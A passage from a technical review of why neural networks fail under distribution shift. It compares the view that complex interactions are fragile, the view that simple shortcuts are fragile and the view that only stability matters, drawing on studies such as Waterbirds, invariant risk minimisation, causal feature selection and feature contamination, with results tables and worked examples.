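A network can encode a feature without using it. The early layers turn an image into a list of internal features, and the last layer weighs these to produce the output. Suppose the early layers distinguish cars from trucks but the last layer gives that distinction almost no weight. Randomising the photographs would then barely change the output. Randomisation therefore tests whether a network *relies* on a feature. To test whether it *encodes* the feature, researchers freeze the network and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the feature from its internal activations.

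In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) applied both tests to joined images, with a digit in the upper half and a vehicle, an item of clothing or another digit in the lower half. In training, the lower half always agreed with the label, while the upper digit agreed in 100%, 99% or 95% of images. At 100%, the networks got every image wrong in the worst-affected group of images whose halves disagreed. A probe could still read the lower half accurately when it showed clothing or digits, but could read cars and trucks accurately only if the upper digit was sometimes wrong in training. Even 1% of exceptions brought the probe close to the accuracy of a network trained without the upper digits. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the original experiment is an extreme case, in which the easy cue has no exceptions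 and the other is much harder to learn.

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, returned to that extreme case with a small four-layer network, and ordinary training again made it rely completely on the digit. In five networks that still relied mainly on the digit, a probe told cars from trucks 65% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Yunis warns that even 65% is probably too high because the probe was nearly as powerful as the network. The networks therefore encoded the photographs weakly at best. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) also raises the possibility that a very strong simplicity bias makes a network lose complex features that were present in its random starting weights.

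Yunis also changed what the network relied on. After each round of training, he identified the three strongest directions in each weight matrix, barred the next network from using them, and trained again from scratch. The first network's strongest directions were recognisable digit detectors. Over successive rounds, as the digit became unusable, the networks relied more on the photographs, until swapping cars and trucks produced errors on more than 60% of images. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell at the same time, because the photographs are harder to classify.

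The method did not carry over to larger networks. Yunis trained ensembles on ImageNet photographs and tested how well their internal features worked on a different collection. Blocking directions gave 30.4%, hardly better than the 29.8% of an ordinary ensemble. Penalising similarity between the members' internal features gave 35.7%, but brought no gain in language models.

### Birds on the wrong background

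The standard test of shortcut learning in photographs is Waterbirds, in which a network classifies birds as waterbirds or landbirds. Each image shows a bird pasted onto a land or water background that usually matches its type. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land and 184 a landbird on water, according to *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026). Researchers report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever combination of bird type and background the network handles worst.

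Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on several versions of the data and tested each network on normal images and on images with the background replaced by plain grey.

| Training data | Worst group, normal images (%) | Worst group, grey background (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird 50% of the time | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background always matches | 38.4 | 94.0 |
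| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The network that had never seen a mismatched bird scored only 38.4% on normal images, but it recognised birds on a grey background almost as well as the other networks did. It had learned what the birds look like, but the background outweighed those features in its predictions. It may have learned some of the features from ImageNet, on which all the networks were pretrained.

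Kirichenko and colleagues also report that each network's output was close to the sum of two scores, one for the background alone and one for the bird alone, so the two features hardly interact. The networks fail because they give the misleading background too much weight, which is a clear case of fragility without a complex interaction between bird and background.

Retraining only a network's last layer may reduce its reliance on misleading cues, and it takes little computation. Kirichenko and colleagues did this with a small set of images in which all groups are equally common, leaving the earlier layers unchanged. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) reports that the method raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 72.9% to 92.6%, with only slight losses elsewhere. In photographs of skin lesions, where the misleading cue is a patch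 in the picture, it raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell markedly. The paper also questions whether retraining the last layer removes every unwanted cue from the network's predictions.

Last-layer retraining needs some images in which the cue and the label disagree. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) treats it as established that retraining fails without such images, and proposes a method that uses the internal features of models trained on images and text together. That method kept worst-group accuracy above 90% even when the background of every training image matched its label.

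*SAGE* (2026) lists Waterbirds and CelebA among the standard benchmarks. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair and the misleading cue is gender. Ordinary training still does badly on both. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training ranged from 20% to 84% depending on the setting, while methods designed for the problem averaged between 63% and 95%. These figures come from a deliberately simple set-up that refits only the last layer.

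Worst-group accuracy can depend on the difficulty of the training images as well as the mix of groups. *Mind the Tail* (2026) compared ways of choosing a small training set from Waterbirds. A random choice gave a worst-group accuracy of 52.3%, and a choice with more birds on mismatched backgrounds gave 63.7%. With the number of images from each group held fixed, choosing difficult images gave 52.2% and choosing easy ones gave 64.0%.

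The same pattern appears in language, where it involves interactions more directly. In the MultiNLI dataset, a model has to decide whether the second sentence of a pair contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* reports that about 76% of the second sentences that contain a negation word are contradictions. A model can exploit this by treating "not" or "never" as a sign of contradiction whatever the other words are. But the effect of a negation depends on the words around it, as in "never fails to impress". The interaction between the negation and those words would still be predictive after a shift that broke the first-order shortcut.

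### Early and late in training

Quanshi Zhang's group found that networks learn low-order interactions first and high-order ones later, as overfitting begins. Work on simplicity bias describes a similar sequence. Networks use statistics that involve pairs of inputs before higher-order ones, as *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) notes in a summary of earlier theory. Zhang's group considers what a network learns first dependable, while the shortcut view is that it may fail under distribution shift.

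In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks on digits whose colour was a misleading cue. The networks learned the colour quickly and only later came to depend mainly on the digit. With data like this, stopping training early, which He and colleagues recommend as a guard against useless high-order interactions, could leave a network that depends on colour. Adding random noise to the images strengthened the reliance on colour, while training on smaller batches of examples weakened it.

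### How the amount of data changes the choice

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory that has room for both kinds of failure. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A description has two parts: the model itself, and the corrections needed where the model predicts badly. With N training examples, the total cost of a model is

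L + N · D,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the model and D is the average number of extra bits per example caused by its imperfect predictions. A simple model has a low L. An accurate one has a low D. Because L is paid once and D is paid for every example, more data favours accuracy over simplicity.

Suppose one model uses a simple shortcut, a second uses the sound feature, and a third also uses complex cues specific to the places where the data was collected. The results below use invented values for L and D, with the lowest in each column in bold.

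| Model | L | D | Cost at N = 1,000 | Cost at N = 10,000 | Cost at N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shortcut | 100 | 0.5 | **600** | 5,100 | 50,100 |
| Sound feature | 1,100 | 0.1 | 1,200 | **2,100** | 11,100 |
| Sound feature plus complex local cues | 9,100 | 0 | 9,100 | 9,100 | **9,100** |

The learner should leave the shortcut when the first two totals are equal, at (1,100 − 100) / (0.5 − 0.1) = 2,500 examples, and move on to the complex local cues at (9,100 − 1,100) / (0.1 − 0) = 80,000. The theory predicts that a model trained on between 2,500 and 80,000 examples will be robust to shift. More data helps below that range, but near its upper limit, holding data back would protect the model by keeping it from switching to the complex cues.

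The complex cues in the third model predict the label on new data from the same places and fail only in new places, so they would count as dependable under the twin test used by Zhang's group. This argument against complex features is therefore separate from the claim that they cause overfitting.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to say whether a digit in an image was below or above five. The digit's colour was a simple shortcut. A pattern of dots along the right edge was a complex one, because the network had to memorise a bank of patterns specific to each source of images. As predicted, networks switched from colour to digit shape as the training set grew. When the dots were the competing cue, networks relied most on shape at intermediate amounts of data, then switched to the dots as the data increased further. Making the colour less reliable reduced the amount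 of data needed for the switch from colour to shape, and enlarging the bank of patterns increased the amount needed for the switch from shape to dots. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

That agreement is impressive, but the theory does not define simplicity independently of how networks learn. To estimate L, Marty and colleagues train networks on data in which only one feature is informative, and add up the extra errors the networks make while they learn it. A simple feature is one that a network learns from few examples. The experiment shows that how quickly networks learn each feature on its own predicts which one they will choose when the features compete. L therefore also depends on the learner. A pretrained network may already have learned much of what a complex feature requires, which would lower the amount of data at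 which it switches to it.

The theory assumes that the competing models use separate features and that a learner switches from one to another all at once, but in the experiments the change was gradual. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that in real tasks many features are partly predictive and interact, so there may be no single dominant feature to switch away from.

### Making larger models simpler

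If simplicity bias were the main cause of fragility, strengthening it should make models worse under shift. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, tested this prediction on CLIP, a family of models trained on captioned images. They call a model simpler when its output responds more to the coarse content of an image, such as large areas of light and dark, relative to fine detail. In one set of models, they strengthened the bias by replacing the activation function with a smoother one. They trained each model further on CIFAR-10 and tested it on two newer test sets for the same ten classes, on corrupted images and under attack. The table gives the accuracies for CLIP with a ResNet-50.

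| Smoothing | Coarse-to-fine ratio | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 | Corrupted images, average | Projected gradient descent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.59 | 96.01 | 90.20 | 86.00 | 79.70 | 41.21 |
| Slight | 2.01 | 96.23 | 90.90 | 86.00 | 79.45 | 40.68 |
| Moderate | 2.24 | 96.36 | 91.35 | 87.65 | 81.25 | 28.07 |
| Strong | 2.39 | 96.69 | 92.30 | 87.15 | 78.63 | 26.59 |

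Strong smoothing raised accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 by 2.1 points and reduced the shift drop from 5.8 to 4.4 points, but the same model lost almost 15 points under attack. On corrupted images, strong smoothing raised accuracy slightly for blur, from 92.3% to 93.9%, but lowered it for shot noise, a kind of random graininess, from 38.6% to 26.2%.

A harder test, iWildCam, uses photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, with shifted data from cameras in other places. Slight smoothing raised the ResNet-50 model's score on the original cameras from 42.5 to 46.2, but its score on the new ones fell slightly, from 27.4 to 27.0. With the larger ResNet-101, slight smoothing raised the score on new cameras from 27.5 to 30.9, but moderate smoothing removed nearly all of that gain. The best amount of simplicity therefore depends on the task and the model.

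The attack results support Shah and colleagues' view that simpler networks are easier to fool, but conflict with the results of Deng and colleagues, whose small-context networks resisted attack best. The studies measure different things, however, since a network can respond mainly to coarse content and still combine many parts of the image. The gains on CIFAR-10.1 show that a stronger preference for simple functions can help under an ordinary shift. They do not refute the shortcut view, because that test set was not designed to make a particular cue unreliable.

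A simpler network may also overfit less. In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gradually blend one training image into another and fit a polynomial to the network's output as the blend changes. A network whose output bends more needs terms of higher degree. Across 27 training configurations of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, each averaged over three runs, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the generalisation gap. Penalising high degrees during training also improved generalisation in several kinds of task, including image and text classification. But the correlation does not show that simpler networks avoid shortcuts, since a network that relies on a shortcut can also have a small gap.

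### Complex shortcuts and sound simple cues

The finding that networks prefer simple features supports the claim that simple features are fragile only if the features that fail under shift tend to be the simple ones. Shah and colleagues hypothesise this, but their experiments cannot test it, because both halves of a joined image predict the label and the experimenter chooses which half to randomise. When they randomised the photographs, their networks performed as well as before, but a network that relied on the photographs would have failed.

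The experiment is better evidence against depending on a single cue, whether simple or complex. Shah and colleagues point out that a network using every predictive feature could lower its confidence when those features conflict. Their network remained confident even when all the complex features contradicted the simple one.

Whether a cue is a shortcut also depends on the task. The background in Waterbirds is the textbook example of a simple shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues obtained similar results when they reversed the task, so that the network had to name the background and the bird was the misleading cue.

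Some shortcuts are complex. Geirhos and colleagues mention that networks classify images using fine patterns that people can hardly see. In the compression experiments, a network generally has to recognise combinations of dots once the bank of dot patterns is large. Whether the star-and-moon shortcut is simple depends on how the input is described. In terms of position, it is a second-order interaction, because neither the shape's height in the image nor its distance from the left edge predicts the label on its own. In terms of pixels, it needs no interaction, because a network can count white pixels in two opposite corners as evidence for "star" and those in the other two as evidence for "moon".

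Li, Gai and Zhang list three current definitions of a shortcut: a feature that fails under shift, one whose link to the label is not causal, or one that small adversarial changes can disrupt. They add that shortcuts of every kind are easy to learn. If shortcuts must be easy to learn, they are simple by definition, and the term excludes complex features that fail under shift.

A network can also learn a misleading feature faster than a sound one when the two are equally simple. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2023) analyses a network with two features of exactly the same form. In the paper's simulation, the sound feature agreed with the label 75% of the time everywhere. The misleading one agreed 90% of the time in one part of the training data and 80% in the other, and this rate could change outside the training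 data. The network learned both features, but it learned the misleading one faster throughout training. Because the features had the same form, the difference came entirely from how well each predicted the training labels.

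## The case that stability matters and complexity does not

In Chen and colleagues' comparison, one could not tell from complexity which feature would keep predicting the label in other settings. According to the third view, this is true in general. A relation between inputs and label survives a shift if it holds both in training and in use, and a combination of ten inputs can meet that condition as well as a single cue.

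### Relations that hold in every environment

This view grew out of work on cause and effect. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, consider data from several *environments*, such as different hospitals or experiments. The environments may differ in many ways, but nothing interferes with how the outcome Y itself arises. The distribution of Y given all its direct causes is then the same in every environment:

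Y = g(direct causes, noise),

with the same function g and the same distribution of noise everywhere. Since g can be any function, it can contain interactions of any order. But if a model omits one of the direct causes, the relation between Y and the others may change from one environment to the next.

Their method, *invariant causal prediction*, tests whether each set of inputs appears to have the same relation to Y in every environment. It then keeps only the inputs that belong to every set that passes. This makes it cautious, because if the environments hardly differ, even the empty set passes and the method selects nothing. It also requires that no environment changes how Y arises, and Peters and colleagues mostly assume that no unrecorded variable influences Y. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) adds that the test covers only the environments in the data, so a relation that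 passes may still fail in a new one.

Selecting inputs makes little sense for photographs, because no single pixel causes the label. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) therefore look for stable internal features. Their method trains a network so that the same last layer is the best choice in every training environment.

They illustrate the idea with a chain in which X₁ influences Y and Y influences X₂. The noise in Y has variance σ², which differs between environments, and the noise in X₂ has variance 1. The best linear prediction of Y from both inputs is

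(X₁ + σ²X₂) / (1 + σ²).

The best rule using both inputs has a weight on X₂ of 0.91 where σ² is 10 and 0.95 where it is 20, so no single rule of this kind is best in both environments. The best rule using X₁ alone has a weight of 1 in both. It is less accurate in these two environments, but it keeps working if something later disturbs X₂.

Arjovsky and colleagues also tested the method on classifying coloured digits as below five or not. They deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so a classifier that identified every digit correctly would score 75%. Colour agreed with the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of test images. Ordinary training gave 87.4% accuracy on the training environments and 17.1% on the test images. Invariant risk minimisation gave 70.8% and 66.9%, close to the 73.5% and 73.0% of a network given only grey images.

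The method needs training environments that share a stable relation and differ enough to expose the unstable ones. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that a relation found in enough varied environments also holds in all the others, but the number of environments required grows with the number of features. They could not prove a similar result for non-linear models, and *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) shows that such a model can come very close to satisfying the invariance condition in training and still behave exactly like an ordinarily trained one on inputs far from the training environments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that the practical version of the method can miss natural invariances even in very simple problems, and can then do worse than ordinary training.

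Stability sometimes requires a more complex model. In another example from Arjovsky and colleagues, Y is the square of a single input X, whose spread around zero varies between environments. The relation never changes, but the only invariant linear rule is to predict zero every time. The same problem arises with interactions, when the stable relation is a product of two inputs and the model can only add them.

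### Three invented cases

In the following cases, the label and all inputs are either +1 or −1, and both labels are equally common. The product x₁x₂ is a second-order interaction. It is +1 when the two inputs agree and −1 when they differ, and neither input alone predicts the label.

| Case | Model | Accuracy in training (%) | Accuracy later (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stable interaction, unstable cue | Follows the single cue | 95 | 10 |
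| | Follows x₁x₂ | 85 | 85 |
| 2. Stable cue, unstable interaction | Follows the single cue | 85 | 85 |
| | Follows x₁x₂ | 95 | 10 |
| 3. Cue whose meaning depends on context | Ignores the context | 82 | 18 |
| | Uses cue and context together | 90 | 90 |

In the first case, the product matches the label 85% of the time everywhere, while the cue matches it 95% of the time in training and 10% after the shift. A learner that maximises training accuracy will follow the cue. Using both doesn't help. If their errors are independent, the best combination weights each by its log-odds of being right in training, which is 2.94 for the cue and 1.73 for the product. The combined model therefore follows the cue whenever the two disagree, and its accuracy also falls to 10%.

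The second case swaps the roles, so the two models' accuracies swap too. The simple model now stays accurate under the shift, while the accuracy of the model with the interaction drops sharply. These accuracies do not depend on how many inputs a rule combines.

These two cases assume that each model has learned its rule perfectly and reads its inputs without error. They also don't show which case is more common in real data, so someone who distrusts complex interactions can accept both calculations and still expect the second case to occur far more often.

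### Leaving out a real interaction

For the third case, suppose a model judges whether a review is favourable from one cue, whether the reviewer wrote "unpredictable" (+1) or "predictable" (−1). In thriller reviews (context A), "unpredictable" is usually praise, and the cue matches the label 90% of the time. In car reviews (context B), "unpredictable" is usually a complaint, and the cue matches the label 10% of the time. Thrillers make up 90% of the training reviews but only 10% of the later ones.

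A model that ignores context learns to treat "unpredictable" as praise. It is right for 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82% of reviews in training, but for only 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 10% = 18% after the shift. A model that uses the interaction treats the word as praise for thrillers and criticism for cars, so it is right 90% of the time whatever the mix of reviews.

Neither kind of review changed in this example. Among thrillers, the average label is 0.8 times the cue, and among cars it is −0.8 times the cue. If thrillers make up a share p of the reviews, the average over all reviews is therefore

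0.8 · (2p − 1) · cue.

The coefficient is +0.64 in training, where p is 0.9, and −0.64 later, where p is 0.1. A model without the interaction has to learn this average, which changes sign when the mix changes. The shift is therefore a correlation shift for the cue alone, but the relation between cue, context and label stays the same.

Statisticians call a model *misspecified* if it cannot express the true relation. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) proves that in linear regression, the slopes of the best-fitting model depend on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the true response is non-linear. The non-linearity can be an omitted interaction or an omitted curve. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) illustrates an omitted curve by fitting a straight line to a curve. The line's slope and intercept depend on which part of the curve the data cover.

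Ordinary tests may not reveal the problem. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) points out that a linear model can look almost correct when the inputs cover a narrow range, and that studies may report different coefficients only because their inputs differ. If all the training reviews were about thrillers, the model that ignores context would score 90% and appear to be missing nothing.

A model that can express the true relation avoids this problem. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) considers shifts that change the inputs but not the relation between inputs and label. For a large class of such problems, the paper proves that maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting a statistical model, needs only the training data to come within a constant factor of the lowest error any method can achieve on the new inputs.

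The usual remedy for a misspecified model is to reweight the training examples to resemble the later mix. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) credits Hidetoshi Shimodaira with showing in 2000 that this correction matters when the model class excludes the true relation. In the review example, each thriller review would count as one ninth of an example and each car review as nine. The model without context would then learn to treat "unpredictable" as a complaint and would score 82% on the later reviews. But reweighting requires knowing the later mix in advance, and that score is still 8 points below the model with the interaction.

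The interaction lowers accuracy if the context rule changes. Suppose drivers come to value unpredictable cars, so the cue matches the label 90% of the time for cars too, while the mix shifts as before. The model that ignores context now scores 90%. The model with the interaction still reverses the cue for cars, so it scores 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 10% = 18%. Including the interaction therefore helps when the mix changes but hurts when the rule changes. If a third kind of review appears, neither model has training data on how the cue works there, and predicting it takes further assumptions.

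### Causal features in new places

If a label's relations to its causes are the stable ones, a model that uses only those causes should do better in new settings than one that uses every feature. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, using 16 classification tasks with tabular data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each data set is divided into "domains", such as different groups of people, and they trained models on some domains and tested them on others.

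They sorted the features using published research. A *causal* feature almost certainly influences the label and is unlikely to be influenced by it. A wider set of *arguably causal* features also includes those that may influence the label and those that both influence it and are influenced by it. In the diabetes task, for instance, 4 of the 25 features count as causal, including education and former smoking. The wider set has 17, including obesity and diet. Another 6, such as high blood pressure, are probably effects of diabetes.

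Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models, including tree ensembles and neural networks. The table gives their main findings. Differences within the margin of error count as ties.

| Finding | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Using all features gave the highest accuracy in both old and new domains | 16 of 16 |
| Models with only causal features essentially predicted the most common label | 7 of 16 |
| The shift drop was significantly smaller with all features than with causal ones | 7 of 16 |
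| The shift drop was about the same with all features as with arguably causal ones | 15 of 16 |
| Adding effects of the label to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains | 5 of 5 |
| Causal training methods, including invariant risk minimisation, did no better than standard models with arguably causal features | 8 of 8 |

Models using causal features had a smaller performance drop than models using all features in only one task, predicting hospital mortality, and only because the causal model predicted the most common label for everyone.

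It is surprising that features that are effects of the label helped, because on their own they were hardly better than a constant guess, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in new domains. They may have helped by interacting with the causal features. But a weak additive contribution could produce the same result, since it may be too small to determine a prediction on its own but large enough to change one that is already near the decision threshold.

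One cause turned out to be unstable. In a task that involves predicting whether students answer a question correctly, the skill being tested, such as rounding, clearly affects the answer, yet removing that feature improved accuracy in new domains. Nastl and Hardt note that social scientists expect causal effects to vary between places. Smaller classes, for example, improved results in Tennessee but much less in California. Such an effect depends on context, as in the third case above, and if the data omit that context, even a true cause has an unstable relation to the label.

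The study is strong evidence against choosing features by their causal role in data like these, but weaker evidence against the stability view, because a feature can be stable without being a cause. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) made this point in a direct reply, *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*. They re-examined three of the tasks with the largest gaps (income, public health coverage and voting) to see how much each feature's relation to the label changed between domains. Many of the largest changes were for features labelled causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, while the relation hardly changed for many non-causal features.

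Machlanski and colleagues conclude that Nastl and Hardt either mislabelled some features or lacked data on hidden common causes. The review example suggests another possibility, which is that a cause interacts with other inputs. The relation between that cause alone and the label can then change with the mix of inputs, even when the full causal rule stays the same.

The reply also includes a simulation, in which y depends on one "causal" input x and several "non-causal" inputs r:

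y = ax + s(b · r) + noise.

In training, s was 1. The model with all inputs predicted better when s stayed at 1, and the model with only x predicted better when s changed to −1. This shows the effect of instability but is weak evidence about causes, because the formula computes y from r as directly as from x, and only the label "non-causal" distinguishes them.

Another objection is that, across many popular tests of generalisation under shift, models with higher accuracy on the original data also have higher accuracy on the shifted data. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that this happens because the tests lack the harmful correlation shifts they are meant to contain. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows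 that pooling very different test examples can also produce the pattern, even if unstable cues do harm in some subsets. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) finds that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the pattern, so that models with higher original accuracy do worse after the shift.

These replies do not undermine Nastl and Hardt's practical advice for the data they studied. Nastl and Hardt also anticipated part of the criticism, writing that their results do not contradict the theory but cast doubt on how often its assumptions hold. Their explanation for why models with all features succeed resembles the theory of well-specified models. If domains differ only in how often each kind of input occurs, the best classifier for one domain is the best for all, and flexible models with all the features may come close to it.

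The study is only indirect evidence about complexity. A model with more features can use more interactions, and the models with the most features did not lose more accuracy under shift. But Nastl and Hardt did not measure which interactions the models used, and a model can combine many features additively, without any interactions.

### Why stable relations are hard to exploit

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give two reasons why ordinary training often beats methods that look for invariance. The training environments usually don't reveal which features are stable, and the stable features alone may predict poorly.

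They give the example of predicting skin cancer in two populations with different skin tones. The causes of the disease are stable predictors, but a model that uses only the causes ignores the symptoms. One symptom looks different in the two populations. If another looks the same in both, adding it makes the model more accurate and just as stable. Someone who knows only the causal structure can't tell whether to include that symptom.

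A few labelled examples from the new population can help. For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues proved that choosing reliably among k candidate models with n such examples requires the models' errors to differ by roughly log(k)/n. Large shifts tend to create large differences, so causal knowledge helps most when the shift is large. New labels can also change which model is best. In the first invented case, they would show that reversing the unstable cue gives 90% accuracy, 5 points more than the stable interaction.

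Finding the right features is hard even without a shift. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026) created 3,450 artificial tables with known causal links. The *Markov boundary* of a label is the smallest set of features that makes all the others redundant: the label's direct causes, its direct effects and the other causes of those effects. Restricting a model to this set lowered the typical prediction error by 35% for ridge regression, a standard linear method, and by 24% for a neural network, but by only 4% for XGBoost, a tree ensemble that already filters out many useless features.

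When Wan and colleagues had to estimate the boundary from data, the estimated sets rarely outperformed using all features. Leaving out a feature that belonged in the set hurt performance more than including one that did not. Extra features add estimation error that shrinks with more data, while the error from a missing feature remains. This helps explain why it is hard to improve on using all features when the unstable ones have not been identified.

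### Learning features that predict nothing

The stability view implies that a network should be safe if the data contain a perfect, stable signal and no misleading correlations. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, show that it can still fail. (This group, at Tsinghua University, is separate from Quanshi Zhang's.)

The task has two classes, +1 and −1. Each input is a sum of core features, whose sign always matches the class, and background features, whose values are independent of it. The core features behave the same way in training and testing, but the background values lie between 0 and 1 in training and between −1 and 0 in testing. A network that used only the core features would make no mistakes in either.

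Zhang, Zhao and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with ReLU units learns the background features anyway. A ReLU unit outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The process has four steps:

1. Because of its random starting weights, a unit responds slightly more to one class, and training strengthens this preference until the unit is active almost only for that class.
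2. Only examples that activate a unit change its weights, so nearly all the changes now come from one class.
3. These examples contain background features with positive values, so the unit's weights on the background grow along with its weights on the core features. In a linear network, examples from the other class would cancel this growth.
4. When the background turns negative in testing, it pulls the unit's input down and can switch the unit off, even though the core features are still there.

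The network's error approaches zero on the training distribution but stays high after the shift. With linear units instead of ReLUs, the weights on the background stay close to zero.

A small example shows that the failure is an interaction. Suppose the core features contribute 1 to a unit's input. If the background contributes 0.5, the output is 1.5, the sum of their separate effects. If the background contributes −1.2, the total input is −0.2 and the output is 0. The core features alone would give 1 and the background alone would give 0, so the second difference is 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1. So for inputs of the class the unit detects, the interaction appears only after the shift.

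This result partly supports the case against complex interactions, because the network learned an interaction the task didn't need, and a linear network would have avoided the failure. It also limits the stability view, because training may not produce the robust model that a stable relation in the data makes possible. A simple shortcut cannot explain the failure, since the background never predicted the label.

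The evidence from large networks is less direct. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues trained networks to reproduce the internal features of CLIP and similar models, which perform unusually well under shifts. The copies matched these models on the original distribution. After a shift, they did better than conventionally trained networks, but on test sets based on ImageNet they closed only about half the gap to the models they copied. They did worse still on wildlife photographs and on DomainNet, a test with images from several domains.

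Zhang, Zhao and colleagues argue that misleading correlations cannot explain this gap, because any such correlations in CLIP's features should affect the original and the copy alike. That is plausible, but a copy that matches CLIP on the training images may still behave differently on other images, and contamination is only one possible cause. In a more direct test, they added red borders unrelated to the label to CIFAR-10 images, and the features a network then learned showed clear differences in colour. They suggest that varied pretraining protects a model by making it represent irrelevant features linearly, without removing them, but they leave proving this to future work.

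### Where the three views disagree

Proponents of each view can accept the arithmetic of the three cases. Their predictions differ because they disagree about what networks learn and which relations tend to last.

| Situation | Complex interactions are fragile | Simple shortcuts are fragile | Only stability matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two relations are equally stable, but one has a higher order | The higher-order one loses more accuracy | No clear prediction | Both do equally well |
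| Training pushes a network towards simpler features | It usually becomes more robust | It usually becomes less robust | It depends on which features are stable |
| The true rule is an interaction, and only the input mix changes | Leaving the interaction out should cost little | Leaving it out removes useful evidence | Leaving it out can be disastrous |
| A model has a small generalisation gap | It should also cope better with shift | It may still rely on a shortcut | The gap says little about stability |

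The first row is the most direct test of whether complexity matters in itself, and there the stability view needs a qualification. Suppose a product of several inputs matches the label 85% of the time, and that in use each recorded input has a 10% chance of being flipped. With s inputs in the product, the accuracy becomes

50% + 35% × 0.8ˢ,

which is 78% for one input, 72% for two and 59% for six. One can say that the noise made the higher-order relation less stable, but then order helps to predict which relations will be unstable.

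Other ways of combining inputs have the opposite effect. If three inputs are copies of the same cue and each has a separate 10% chance of being flipped, a majority vote gives the wrong value only 2.8% of the time. Predicting from the vote gives 83% accuracy, compared with 78% for a single copy. The vote includes a third-order interaction, since it equals (a + b + c − abc)/2 for inputs a, b and c. The effect of interaction order under noise therefore depends on whether the inputs are redundant or must all be correct.

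## Whether overfitting and adversarial weakness predict failure under shift

Most of the experiments that count against complex interactions show a larger generalisation gap or lower accuracy under adversarial attack. These findings are relevant to distribution shift only if models with either weakness also tend to fail when their data change for ordinary reasons, such as a new hospital or camera.

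### Accuracy before and after a shift

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large image networks. They measured each model's accuracy on new data from its training distribution and on shifted data, then plotted one against the other. They rescaled both axes with the probit function Φ⁻¹, which converts an accuracy into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On many data sets, the models then lay almost exactly on a straight line, as measured by R².

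| Training data | Shifted data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same photographs with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in other places, pretrained models | 0.881 | 66 |
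| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in other places, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

Miller and colleagues also varied the strength of regularisation, the length of training and the amount of training data, from 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10. These are standard ways to change how much a model overfits. All three moved models along the line rather than off it (R² = 0.99 in each case).

A simple model of the data shows how such a line can arise. Suppose the inputs of class y, which is +1 or −1, scatter around the point yμ with the same spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ, scaled to length 1, then has accuracy Φ(θ·μ/σ). A shift moves μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and changes the spread to γσ. Substituting these values gives

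Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) + (β/γσ) · (θ·Δ).

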